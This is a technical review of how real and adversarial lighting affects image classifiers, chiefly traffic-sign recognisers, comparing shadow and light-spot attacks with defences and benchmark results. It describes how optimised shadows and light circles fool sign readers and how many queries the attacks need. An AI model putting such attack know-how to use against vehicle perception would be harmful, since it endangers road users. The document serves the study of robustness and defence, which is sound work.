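Most rooms have several lamps. If four equal lamps light a wall and a chair blocks one of them, three-quarters of the light remains, and $k$ for a near-white wall is about 0.89. The lightest shadow that Zhong and colleagues tested had a $k$ of 0.70 and removed more than twice as much light. A strong LAB shadow is therefore a poor model of shadows in an ordinary office, but a fair model of those in a dark room with a single desk lamp.

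Lamps in a room are also often close to the things they light, and the nine coefficients don't account for this. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a reading lamp 50 centimetres from someone's forehead and 70 from the chin puts nearly twice as much light on the forehead as on the chin.

Indoor scenes often mix light of different colours, such as bluish daylight from a window and orange light from a warm lamp. A camera's white balance usually applies one correction to the whole frame, so correcting for the lamp turns the window side blue. The single set of nine coefficients that Zhang and colleagues use can't produce this difference in colour, although a separate set of nine for each colour channel could. The two-colour gradients that Yang and colleagues feed to IC-Light come much closer, before the search over single pixels distorts them.

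Some cheap lamps on mains power also flicker, 100 or 120 times a second depending on the country. At an exposure of 1/1000 second, a camera can catch the lamp at its brightest or its dimmest. Most cameras also read the picture row by row, which turns the flicker into dark and light bands. An exposure of 1/100 second removes the bands from a 100-hertz flicker because it averages over one whole cycle. Zhong and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Athena Sayles and others, that lit an object with rapidly varying light to produce such patterns. None of the relighting methods includes the camera's timing, so none can produce flicker bands by design.

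### Night

At night, little light reaches the camera. Photons arrive at a pixel at random moments, so if a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, its count varies by about $\sqrt N$ from one exposure to the next. That variation is 1 per cent with 10,000 photons and 10 per cent with 100. The sensor's electronics add more noise. Raising the ISO setting brightens the picture, but the sensor still collects no more photons.

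Relighting a daytime photo can't reproduce the noise of a real night photo. If a formula dims the photo a hundredfold, it shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the noise stays at 1 per cent of the signal, where a real night photo would have at least 10 per cent. *DarkQA* (2025), a test of vision-language models in dark indoor scenes, avoids the problem by simulating both the loss of light and the noise in the sensor's raw data, before it is processed into a picture. It also checks the simulation against pairs of real photographs.

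The other remedy for darkness is a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. If a car travels at 54 km/h towards a sign that is 60 centimetres wide, ten metres ahead and three metres to the side, the sign's image moves sideways by about a quarter of its own width during an exposure of 1/30 second. At 1/1000 second it moves by less than 1 per cent of its width, but the camera collects only 3 per cent as much light.

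Light from an oncoming car's headlights scatters inside the camera lens and adds brightness across the picture, which reduces contrast. If it adds 0.2 to white paint at 0.76 and black paint at 0.03, the white goes from 25 times as bright as the black to only about 4 times. The constant that DeepTest added to every pixel imitates this effect fairly well. Road signs are retroreflective, so they also reflect a car's own headlights back toward it. That makes them easy to see, but a very bright sign can saturate the sensor, and no later processing can restore the lost detail. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) ranks exposure and video-compression errors as the two conditions that hurt sign detection most, and attributes the harm from exposure to saturation of the details that identify a sign.

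Old low-pressure sodium street lamps can remove colour altogether. They emit almost pure yellow light, so a sign's red rim and blue disc both look dark. Scaling the camera's red, green and blue values cannot bring the colours back, because the sign had almost no red or blue light to reflect.

The table sets these effects against the three methods.

| Effect | Nine-coefficient relighting | LAB shadow | Diffusion relighting |
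|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the sun | Shading on faces and other curved objects, no cast shadows | Shadow's place and, roughly, its darkness | Plausible, without calculated geometry |
| Blue skylight in shadows | No | No | Probably |
| Soft shadow edges | No | Only if $k$ varied across the rim | Yes, though the width may be wrong |
| Several lamps | Yes, if they are distant | Faint shadows, with $k$ near 1 | Yes |
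| Mixed colours | Only with separate numbers per channel | No | Yes |
| Flicker bands | No | No | Not by design |
| Photon noise and motion blur | No | No | Unlikely |
| Headlight glare | No | No, it only darkens | Sometimes |
| Single-colour street lamps | No | No | A tint, but perhaps not the lost colours |

The last column is partly guesswork, since IC-Light learned from examples and has no formula to inspect. In related work on night scenes, *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) argues that generative models often introduce artefacts when they turn day pictures into night pictures, and miss glare, reflections and sensor noise. It also cites an earlier study in which results on such pictures did not predict how a model performs on real nights.

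An attack or a training procedure could add noise and blur to the relit pictures, much as Zhong and colleagues blurred the altered copies in their search for physical shadows. This would reproduce more of the effects of night than any of the three lighting models alone.

### Ordinary models under changed light and camera settings

Measuring the harm from light that nobody optimised as an attack requires photographs of the same things in different conditions. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) made such a set, ImageNet-ES, in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. In a dark room, they showed 2,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, on a large screen and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied the ISO, shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening), and also let the camera choose its own exposure. The set has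 202,000 photographs.

A screen makes its own light, so the ceiling lamps have little effect on how its pictures look. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 1,000 of the pictures printed on A4 sheets and photographed under six settings of the two lamps, which differed in strength and direction. This set is called ImageNet-ES Diverse. The next table gives the accuracy of ordinary models when the camera set its own exposure.

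| Model | Original pictures | Photos of the screen | Photos of the prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50 with more data and digital augmentation | 87.0% | 53.2% | 36.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP, 632 million parameters | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |
| Mean of twelve models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% |

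These losses are as large as those from many attacks, but the lighting explains only a small part of them. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that a CLIP model with 87.6 per cent accuracy on the original pictures scored between 34.9 and 39.4 per cent on the prints, depending on the lamps. On the screen it scored 50.9 per cent with the lights on and 47.0 with them off. Changing the lamps shifted accuracy by less than 5 points, and the other 40 to 50 points of loss come from something that all the photographs share.

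Much of that loss seems to come from exposure. When the camera took 27 photos of each scene with different manual settings and the model used the one on which it was most confident, the twelve models averaged 85.6 per cent on the screen and 59.8 per cent on the prints. This recovers nearly the whole loss on the screen but leaves the prints about 30 points short, perhaps because of the printing or the paper. Baek and Han's team also report 77.3 per cent on the prints for an ideal choice of setting, but making that choice requires knowing the right answer. That figure counts a scene as correct if the model is right on any of the 27 photos, so lucky guesses inflate it.

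Automatic exposure also offsets part of the effect of a change in light. In ImageNet-ES, switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the model, when the camera adjusted its own settings, and by up to 18.2 points when the settings were fixed. The robot camera that compensated for dimmer room light shows the same effect.

Both sets are limited as a comparison with the attacks because they hardly test the direction of light. A flat sheet or screen has no raised parts to shade it, and nothing else in the studio cast a shadow on it, so each picture keeps the shading from when the scene was first photographed. The sets test the strength of the light and the handling of exposure. Baek and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 study that photographing a screen misses how light interacts with real three-dimensional objects.

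### Digital brightness changes against real photographs

Real light seems to differ from a digital adjustment in more than size. If size were the only difference, a model could learn to cope with real light from altered copies of ordinary photos. Im and colleagues tried seven methods that adapt a CLIP model to each test photo by combining its answers on many altered copies. When the copies also varied in hue, saturation and brightness, all seven did worse on the screen photos, by up to 8 points. Such changes can't recover detail that the exposure has already lost.

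The other result comes from training. In the 2024 study, the team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, a standard set of digitally corrupted pictures:

| Training pictures | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with simple and advanced digital changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
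| Cropped, resized and flipped, half of them studio photos | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Training with digital changes raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the digital test but lowered it by half a point on real photographs. Training with real photographs raised accuracy on real photographs by 6.2 points, but they came from the same studio, screen and camera as the test photos, so part of that gain may not carry over to another room. The half-point loss seems to contradict the earlier table, where the public ResNet-50 with digital augmentation did 21 points better on the screen. That model had also trained on a larger collection, so the augmentation can't explain the whole gain.

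None of this training included a search for the worst light, so it doesn't test adversarial relighting. But it shows that gains on synthetic changes and gains on photographs don't always occur together within one experiment.

Vision-language models also lose accuracy in the dark. *DarkQA* reports consistent losses across models as light falls and noise grows. Brightening the images with software first helped at some levels of darkness, but unreliably. In *SynDORBench* (2026), which tests such models under limited visibility, many reach an F1 score of 0.8 by day, but none does at night. (F1 is high only when a model finds most of the targets and raises few false alarms.) Image enhancement recovered part of the loss, with modest gains for two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family. These two were the best overall and often beat larger models in the family, but some mid-sized models showed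 promise of overtaking them at night. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model copes with less light.

### How often does ordinary light hide a road sign?

The measurements so far cover how much accuracy falls in a given condition, but not how often a driver would meet it. Large collections of driving footage give a partial answer. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a detector on a dataset from the chip maker Qualcomm, mostly recorded by day. The daytime part has 145,412 sequences and had the highest share of missed signs of any lighting condition, at 0.67 per cent. Signs stand out against the dark at night because headlights make them shine.

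The suggested causes of the daytime misses are cluttered backgrounds, worn signs and higher speeds that leave less time to see each sign. In these figures, road type mattered more than light, with a miss ratio of 0.66 per cent on rural roads and 1.16 per cent on highways. Natural shadows may also have caused some daytime misses, but they can't have hidden more signs than this detector missed in total, so they affected at most about one sign in 150. The miss ratio covers only signs that the system failed to find, so it would not include a sign misread because a shadow turned a 25 into a 35.

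*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports much worse results at night. It ran a two-stage sign reader on a small in-car computer and processed the video as a continuous stream. On rural roads without street lighting, the detector's mean average precision was 56.6 per cent. This measure rewards finding signs without false alarms, and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The classifier's precision on the signs that the detector found was 68.1 per cent, which the study describes as still competitive. It attributes the difference to the headlights. A cropped sign is bright and fills the picture, while the detector has to find the sign in a large dark frame with a few very bright spots. Hsiao and colleagues also measured about the same clean accuracy on cropped signs by day and at night, so night seems to affect mainly the detection step.

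The two road studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they count misses differently. One scores each frame, while the other apparently counts a sign as missed only if the system doesn't detect it at any point in the approach. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a sign in 40 per cent of frames would miss it in ten frames running about once in 10,000 approaches. They aren't independent, because a sign in deep shade or against a low sun tends to stay that way from one frame to the next, but a few good frames are often enough to detect it. The Indian roads in *Beyond Benchmarks* and the single video for each condition may also explain some of the difference.

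Counting the signs that carry a natural shadow and measuring how often a recognizer misreads them would answer the question more directly. Zhong and colleagues could have started by running the same two networks on the dark and shaded signs they removed from LISA and GTSRB. This would have given an error rate for natural shade to compare with the attack's success rates.

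## Does training against shadows and relighting stop those attacks?

None of the teams that relit photographs to fool face recognisers or vision-language models retrained a model on the relit images, so most of the evidence on defences comes from traffic signs. Retraining helps there, but many attacks still succeed. With the best-known method, the shadow attack still worked on well over half of the signs, and several of the better results come from tests against attacks that were easier to stop.

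### What a full worst-case search would cost

Worst-case lighting training needs a new search for every training image in every epoch (one pass through the training set). GTSRB has about 39,000 training photographs. At $k = 0.43$, the average darkness of real shadows, the search by Zhong and colleagues needed about 127 queries to fool the GTSRB network. Each query is a forward pass (one run of the network on one picture), so an epoch would take about 5 million forward passes. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image, which together take roughly as much computing as three forward passes, so the search alone would take more than forty times as much computing as ordinary training.

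The true figure is higher than 127, because that number covers only the searches that succeeded, and a failed search uses all five of its runs. The attack also stops at the first shadow that changes the label, whereas worst-case training needs the shadow with the highest loss, so the search would have to continue. Searches also take longer as training makes the network harder to fool.

| How the trainer picks the shadow | Extra forward passes per GTSRB epoch |
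|---|---|
| One at random | 0 |
| Worst of ten random shadows | 390,000 |
| Search against the original network | 5 million |
| Search against the network after random-shadow training | 18 million |

Zhong and colleagues rejected the full search as too slow, but it might be practical for networks this small. At 10,000 small images a second, 5 million passes take about eight minutes, although drawing the shadows could take longer than classifying them. Relighting a face takes even less computation, at ten steps per photo. The search is much slower for large robot models. Watanabe and colleagues needed 4 to 14 hours on one graphics processor to find a single harmful spotlight, and their simulated training runs took about 114 hours each. Repeating the search 30 times would add 120 to 420 hours.

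### One random shadow per photograph

Zhong and colleagues instead put one shadow with random corners and darkness on each training photograph in each epoch. This is random lighting augmentation because it does not search for shadows that fool the network, though later papers often call it adversarial training. They then ran the full attack on the retrained networks at $k = 0.43$.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean queries per successful attack |
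|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, original | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA, retrained | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| GTSRB, original | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| GTSRB, retrained | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

The gain is large, and clean accuracy falls by less than 0.1 point. The attack still succeeds on 59 per cent of the LISA signs and 74 per cent of the GTSRB signs, although harmful shadows became four to nine times harder to find.

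Training on random shadows misses these cases because harmful shadows are rare. Suppose that one random shadow in 500 fools the network on a certain photo. If training draws one shadow per epoch for that photo, it has about a 6 per cent chance of drawing a harmful one in 30 epochs. Drawing ten each time and training on the worst would raise the chance to 45 per cent. The attacker's swarm search, with a few hundred queries, will probably find one.

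The training signal is weak for the same reason. If the loss is close to 0 on 499 shadows and 5 on the remaining one, the average is about 0.01, and the weights hardly change. Random training therefore mostly uses shadows that the network already handles. Presumably it works as well as it does because photos of the same sign resemble one another, so a shadow drawn for one photo also teaches the network something about the others.

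In robot simulations, random changes did much better. The training that also varied hue, which later made the real arm ignore colour, restored almost everything in simulation:

| Simulated task set | Standard light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Long tasks | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

These success rates are for the retrained model. Without retraining, the optimised spotlight reduced success to zero on all three sets. One explanation is that the spotlight attack must find a single lamp setting for a whole set of tasks, while the shadow attack tailors a triangle to each photo. But on two of the three sets the optimised lamp did no more harm than random lamps, which is odd because the search is meant to find the most harmful setting. Either the search found nothing worse than random lamps,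 or Watanabe and colleagues reused the lamp they had optimised against the undefended model, and they don't make clear which.

Zhong and colleagues' results don't show whether training on random shadows helps with natural shade. Their test photographs are real, but both the clean scores and the attack results seem to leave out the dark signs. The test on the real robot arm included ordinary light, but only in one laboratory.

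### Retraining on spots of light

Hsiao and colleagues retrained their four sign-recognition networks on images from their attack, which adds a bright circle to the sign. They compared this with three defences that clean up the image before it reaches the network: JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and NRP, a separate network trained to remove adversarial changes. The table shows attack success rates on daytime images after 120 queries.

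| Network | No defence | JPEG | Resize and pad | NRP | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, network 1 | 65% | 61% | 67% | 68% | 18% |
| GTSRB, network 2 | 61% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| LISA, network 1 | 82% | 76% | 76% | 78% | 21% |
| LISA, network 2 | 73% | 68% | 77% | 77% | 12% |

The clean-up methods have almost no effect, probably because they target fine noise and a bright circle is large and smooth. Retraining cuts the attack's success rate by 44 to 61 percentage points, far more than training on random shadows did against the shadow attack.

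Much of that difference may come from the test's limit of 120 queries. Hsiao and colleagues chose that limit because the success rate on undefended networks levelled off there. After Zhong and colleagues' retraining, however, a successful attack on the LISA network took 850 queries on average, so a limit of 120 would have counted most of those successes as failures. The circle is also easier to cover in training than a triangle, because it has only three numbers to search instead of six.

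The same light-drawing network generated the spots for both training and testing, so the retrained classifiers may partly have learned to ignore the kind of spots it draws. Testing them with the flashlight or the mirror would have settled this, but the main paper reports no such test. It also has no results for them against shadows or at night, when the original classifiers were easier to fool. It doesn't report their clean accuracy either, so the paper doesn't show how they perform on unattacked photographs in any light.

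### Edge maps as an extra input

In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022), Wang, Mayor and colleagues (not the Wang team that tested production cars) give the network a second, black-and-white view of the sign, which a shadow should change less than it changes the photo. They tried two ways of making this view.

An adaptive threshold turns a pixel white if it is brighter than a weighted average of the 3 × 3 block around it, and black otherwise. For example, a pixel of 0.60 in a block that averages 0.50 turns white. If a shadow leaves 15 per cent of the light, the values become 0.090 and 0.075, and the pixel still turns white. The black-and-white map therefore changes mainly along the border of the shadow.

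The other version uses Canny edge detection, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. It compares each change with limits set for the whole picture, here a third above and below the median pixel value. A dark shadow shrinks the change between a digit and its background but leaves the limits roughly the same, so some real edges can vanish. The team therefore expected dark shadows to degrade the edge map more.

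They add the map to the photo as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, so only the network's first layer has to change. The training set contains four versions of the data, with and without random shadows, and with and without shearing, rotation and shifting. The table shows robust accuracy on GTSRB for three darkness factors, averaged over five trials.

| Defence | $k = 0.20$ | $k = 0.43$ | $k = 0.70$ |
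|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| Random shadows, as in Zhong and colleagues | 15.9% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| Threshold map | 73.8% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Edge map | 75.4% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

Clean accuracy was about 98 per cent with the defence, roughly a point lower than without it. The threshold map varies less with darkness, as the team predicted, but the edge map does better at every darkness they tested. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, since the geometric changes in training may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues call their defence a starting point, because 78 per cent is too low for reading road signs.

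Their table of query counts makes the defence look harder to attack than it is. At $k = 0.43$, it lists 126 queries for Zhong and colleagues' retrained network, but that is the count for the undefended network, and the rest of the row also matches the undefended counts almost digit for digit. The retrained network actually needed 465 queries, about as many as the edge map (456) and more than the threshold map (355). The maps make harmful shadows rarer, but where one exists, the search finds it about as quickly as against random-shadow training.

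### Did the attacker adapt?

A defence can look strong because the attack was designed for an undefended model. Researchers therefore ask for an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and redesigns the attack around it. Wang and colleagues ran the original shadow code against their defended networks. The swarm search used the defended network's confidence scores, so it searched for shadows that fool that network in particular, but they did not change the search to exploit the extra channel.

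Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the black-and-white map causes gradient masking, which hides the derivatives many attacks follow, because a pixel that flips between black and white has no useful slope. They answer that the defence also withstands attacks that need no derivatives, including the shadow attack. That is a fair point, but a map that changes in jumps also gives a swarm search less information to work with. An attacker who knew about the map could run the shadow's border along a digit to add a false stroke to the map, and shadows with nine corners would help with that. The easiest change would be more restarts, which added little on the original network but would probably add more where harmful shadows are rare.

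The team also tries to express the shadow attack as a limit on pixel change, which would allow a guarantee against every change within that limit. Their bound is proportional to $100\,(1-k)$, or 57 units of lightness at $k = 0.43$. It is doubtful because it treats the conversion from LAB to RGB as a matrix multiplication, while the standard conversion cubes the lightness. A limit this wide would also include changes that erase the sign. For their test photographs, they kept the filter that removes dark signs, so the 78 per cent, like Zhong and colleagues' figures, can't be used to judge performance in natural shade or dim light.

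### Training on descriptions instead of shadows

A defence from August 2026 uses no altered pictures in training. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, have a vision-language model describe each kind of sign in a sentence, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. The text half of a CLIP-type model turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into embeddings, which stay fixed. The sign classifier then trains on ordinary photos with the loss

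$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}} + \mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{proto}}$$

The first term of the training loss is the usual classification loss. The second pulls the features of each photo towards the text embedding of the right sign's description and away from those of other signs. The third gives partial credit to signs with similar names, so a 50 sign is closer to a 60 sign than to a stop sign. After training, the classifier doesn't need the text embeddings, so it runs as fast as before.

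The test covered shadows and spots of light. "Plain" networks trained with the first term alone, and the numbers are accuracy on attacked images.

| Data | Network | Shadow, plain | Shadow, with text | Light, plain | Light, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-34 | 56.7% | 65.9% | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| GTSRB | Swin-T | 71.1% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
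| GTSRB | ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 76.3% | 71.1% | 75.4% |
| LISA | ResNet-18 | 61.6% | 66.3% | 48.4% | 50.9% |
| LISA | ResNet-34 | 58.4% | 64.8% | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| LISA | Swin-T | 60.5% | 65.1% | 40.8% | 52.1% |
| LISA | ViT-B/16 | 60.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% | 44.7% |

Every entry improves, by 1 to 13 points. But MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed all the attacks on the two small networks that Zhong and colleagues used, then fed the same pictures to the other networks. They never ran the attack search directly against a network trained with text, and left that test for future work. Reusing the pictures explains why even the plain networks score 57 to 71 per cent under shadows, when the direct attack left the small GTSRB network with under 10. The figures measure how well shadows designed for one network carry over to another, so they can't be compared with the robust accuracies of Zhong and colleagues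 or Wang and colleagues.

There are other reasons for caution. Adding the published gains to the published baselines gives all four networks a clean GTSRB accuracy of 99.99 per cent, or about one error in the 12,630 test photos. Hsiao and colleagues cite 99.7 per cent for a strong public model. That four different designs reached the same near-perfect score suggests a mistake in the table or an overlap between training and test photos. Several results for histogram equalisation, a rival defence, differ from the baseline by 0.001 percentage points, which is less than the effect of misclassifying a single photo.

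The control experiment is more convincing. When the team replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed GTSRB signs was 6.4 points below the plain network's, whereas with the real descriptions it was 12.5 points above. So the content of the text seems to matter. Of the eight combinations of weights tried for the two extra terms, setting both to 1 gave the best overall results. With both set to 2, the network did worse on clean and spotlit signs than one with plain training. The team compared the weights on the same attacked pictures it used to measure the gain, so some of that gain may come from choosing the combination that scored best.

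The nine rival defences don't include training on shadows, because the comparison allowed only clean training photos. The closest of them, training with blur and noise, lowered accuracy on shadowed GTSRB signs by 13 to 23 points. Resistance to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) measures this for twelve attacks, none of which is a cast shadow. A network trained against small warps of the picture kept 56.2 per cent accuracy under warping but only 5.7 per cent under an attack that recolours the image, which is probably the nearest thing to a lighting change in the set. Adding a penalty term to the training raised accuracy under recolouring to 53.6 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. Training against small pixel changes gave 56.3 per cent under recolouring without any penalty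 term, so whether resistance carries over depends on the pair of attacks. The sign studies include no comparable test. Zhong and colleagues didn't try their shadow-trained networks on spots of light, and Hsiao and colleagues didn't try their own networks on shadows.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues did test on the standard clean photos, which in GTSRB include dark and shaded signs. But they report one accuracy for the whole set, so we can't tell whether the training helped in poor light. The 99.99 per cent figure also makes the clean gains hard to trust. Their only physical test used printed patches. The text-trained networks read 12 of 16 photographs correctly, and the plain ones read 6.

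### Outvoting the camera with old photographs

A car could also ignore the shadow by checking what the sign looked like before. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, use the LISA network to classify the current picture of a sign and three older pictures of it from Google Street View, then use the majority label.

They tested five signs: stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn right. The network misread all five when a digital shadow was added to the current picture, with confidences between 78 and 94 per cent. The vote corrected all five. A network retrained in Zhong and colleagues' way read only the stop and yield signs correctly. On the other three it gave the same wrong answers as the original network, although the search had targeted only the original.

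The perfect score is little evidence of how well the network handles shadows. It read all 15 older pictures correctly, so three correct votes outnumbered one wrong vote every time, whatever the current picture showed. A car that works like this is in effect relying on a map. That is sensible, and it would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it, unless the attacker can also falsify the car's position or the stored pictures. But it fails on new signs, and when a town lowers a speed limit, the old pictures outvote the correct new one. Etim and Szefer suggest that the car issue a warning when the current reading disagrees with the old ones, but an attacker could then trigger warnings at will with a piece of cardboard.

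The 15 older pictures are real, unattacked photographs, but they don't test the network in difficult light. Etim and Szefer note that Street View pictures are usually taken on clear, sunny days, which they count as an advantage because such pictures are easy to classify. The vote would therefore probably also help at dusk or in fog, when the camera's own picture is poor, as long as the car can determine its location.

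## Does worst-case lighting training help under real indoor lights?

Studies defending sign recognition against shadows and spots of light measured success almost entirely on attacked images. Wong and Kolter also tested on photographs of indoor scenes under real, varied light. On these photographs, worst-case training beat training under one fixed light by 4.5 percentage points. But it did 3.5 points worse than plain training on real photographs taken under many lights, and about the same as training on random samples from the same lighting set. It did best only when the test light was also adversarial.

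### A thousand scenes and a flash on motors

The photographs come from *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues, 2019). The team set up 1,016 small scenes of household and office clutter in 95 rooms and photographed each one with a single camera flash pointed in 25 different directions. Two small motors turned the flash between shots. In 18 of the directions, the flash pointed at a wall or ceiling outside the picture, and light reflected from there lit the scene. In the other 7, the beam hit some or all of the scene directly.

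These are real photographs, but they were not taken in ordinary room light. Murmann and colleagues switched off the lamps and closed the blinds, which kept all other light below 1 per cent of the flash. *VIDIT* (2020), a later dataset of virtual scenes for relighting research, notes that the light source in these photographs never changes. Murmann and colleagues also placed a grey sphere in every scene and used it to even out the brightness and colour of the pictures. The photographs therefore vary mostly in the direction and softness of the light, whereas the studio photographs of screens and prints in ImageNet-ES varied its strength and hardly tested its direction.

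Murmann and colleagues describe other limitations of the dataset. Bounced light is softer than light from a bare bulb, and 25 directions are too few to capture how highlights move over shiny surfaces. Each scene must also stay still for several minutes, so the pictures contain no people. When the team trained a network on the dataset to correct mixed light colours, the network's most noticeable failures were on skin.

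There is a little evidence that what a network learns from flash photos carries over to ordinary indoor lighting. The team trained another network to estimate the direction of the light from a single photo, and it also gave sensible estimates for an office under its regular lights. But they show only a few such pictures, and estimating the light is a different task from recognising objects when the light changes.

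### Learning a lighting set from pairs of photographs

Because the camera and the objects stay put, any two photographs of a scene differ only in light. Wong and Kolter used such pairs to train a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. The encoder sees both photographs, $x$ and $\tilde x$, and summarises the change of light in a code $z$ of 256 numbers. The prior network sees only $x$ and predicts which codes are plausible for that scene. The generator takes $x$ and a code and draws the scene under the new light. (Robey and colleagues learn their model of lighting from unpaired pictures, which are easier to collect.)

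The encoder and the prior network both output a bell-shaped distribution over codes, with a mean and a spread for each number. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid \tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \tilde x,x)\,\big\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z\mid x)$ the prior network's. The first term is high when the generator reproduces the second photograph well. On its own, it would let the encoder pack the whole second photograph into the code, and nobody would know which codes to use for a new scene. The second term prevents this. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, so the encoder pays a price for codes that the prior network would not expect.

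After training, the encoder is no longer needed. With the prior network's mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$, the lighting set is

$$\mathcal S(x)=\big\{\,g\big(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\cdot u,\;x\big)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\epsilon\,\big\}$$

where $g$ is the generator. Wong and Kolter chose the radius $\epsilon$ as the smallest one that covers the code of every real lighting pair in their validation scenes, which gave 17. Half of the real codes lie within 7.35 and three-quarters within 8.81, so the most unusual pairs roughly double the radius.

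They measure how well the set meets their two criteria, containing something close to each real change of light ("necessary subset") and giving those changes a high probability ("sufficient likelihood"). Compared with the real photograph, the closest picture in the set had a mean squared error of 0.006 per pixel, and random draws had 0.049. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are typical errors of about 20 and 56 levels out of 255. The larger error is partly unavoidable because a random draw usually shows a different light from the one in the photograph. But an error of 20 levels is visible even in the best match, so the set only approximates real light.

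Wong and Kolter prove that training the autoencoder well limits both errors, but neither criterion keeps bad pictures out of the set. They illustrate this with a function whose average shrinks towards zero while its peak grows without limit. A generator could likewise be accurate for nearly every code and badly wrong for a few, and a search for the worst lighting is likely to find those few.

These photographs can also define a set of lighting changes without a generator. Because light adds, a weighted sum of the 25 pictures shows the scene as it would look with several flashes firing at once. Murmann and colleagues trained their colour-correcting network on such sums, with random colours and strengths for up to four lights. Wong and Kolter did not try a worst-case search over the weights, which would avoid the generator's image errors but be limited to the directions that the flash covered.

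### Searching over codes

The search for the worst light works on the code and never touches pixels directly. It starts from no change, $\delta=0$, and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2},\qquad v=\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(h(g(z+\delta,x)),\,y\big)$$

Here $h$ is the model under attack, $y$ the correct answer and $\alpha$ the step length. The derivative $v$, computed back through both the model and the generator, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If $\delta$ becomes longer than $\epsilon$, the search shrinks it to length $\epsilon$. Training then adjusts the model's weights on the resulting picture, as in other worst-case training. On one graphics card, the autoencoder took 16 hours to train and the worst-case training another 12. The computation was therefore manageable here, whereas Zhong and colleagues gave up a full search for shadows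 because it required too much.

The search can use codes up to a length of 17, and random draws are almost that long. Each of the 256 numbers in a random draw has a typical size of 1, so the whole draw has a length of about $\sqrt{256}=16$. But that length is spread over all 256 directions, so a random draw moves by only about 1 along any one direction that harms the model, while the search can move the full 17.

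### Results on 30 unseen scenes

The task was material segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel with a material such as fabric, plastic or paper. Wong and Kolter trained four models and tested them on 30 scenes not used in training. They trained one model under a single, neutral-looking flash direction, one on the real photographs under all the lights, and two on pictures from the learned set, drawn at random for one and by the worst-case search for the other. The table gives the percentage of pixels labeled correctly under real light and under attacks of three strengths.

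| Training pictures | Real lights | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 8.81 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs, varied light | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Worst case from the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Under real light, nearly all of the benefit of worst-case training comes from seeing varied light. Training on random samples of light raises accuracy by 4.3 points over training on the fixed light, and searching for the worst-case light adds only 0.2 more. Under the strongest attack, the search adds 10.7 points to random sampling. Judged by the last column alone, worst-case training looks clearly the best of the four methods, but in ordinary use it is 3.5 points less accurate than plain training on the photographs.

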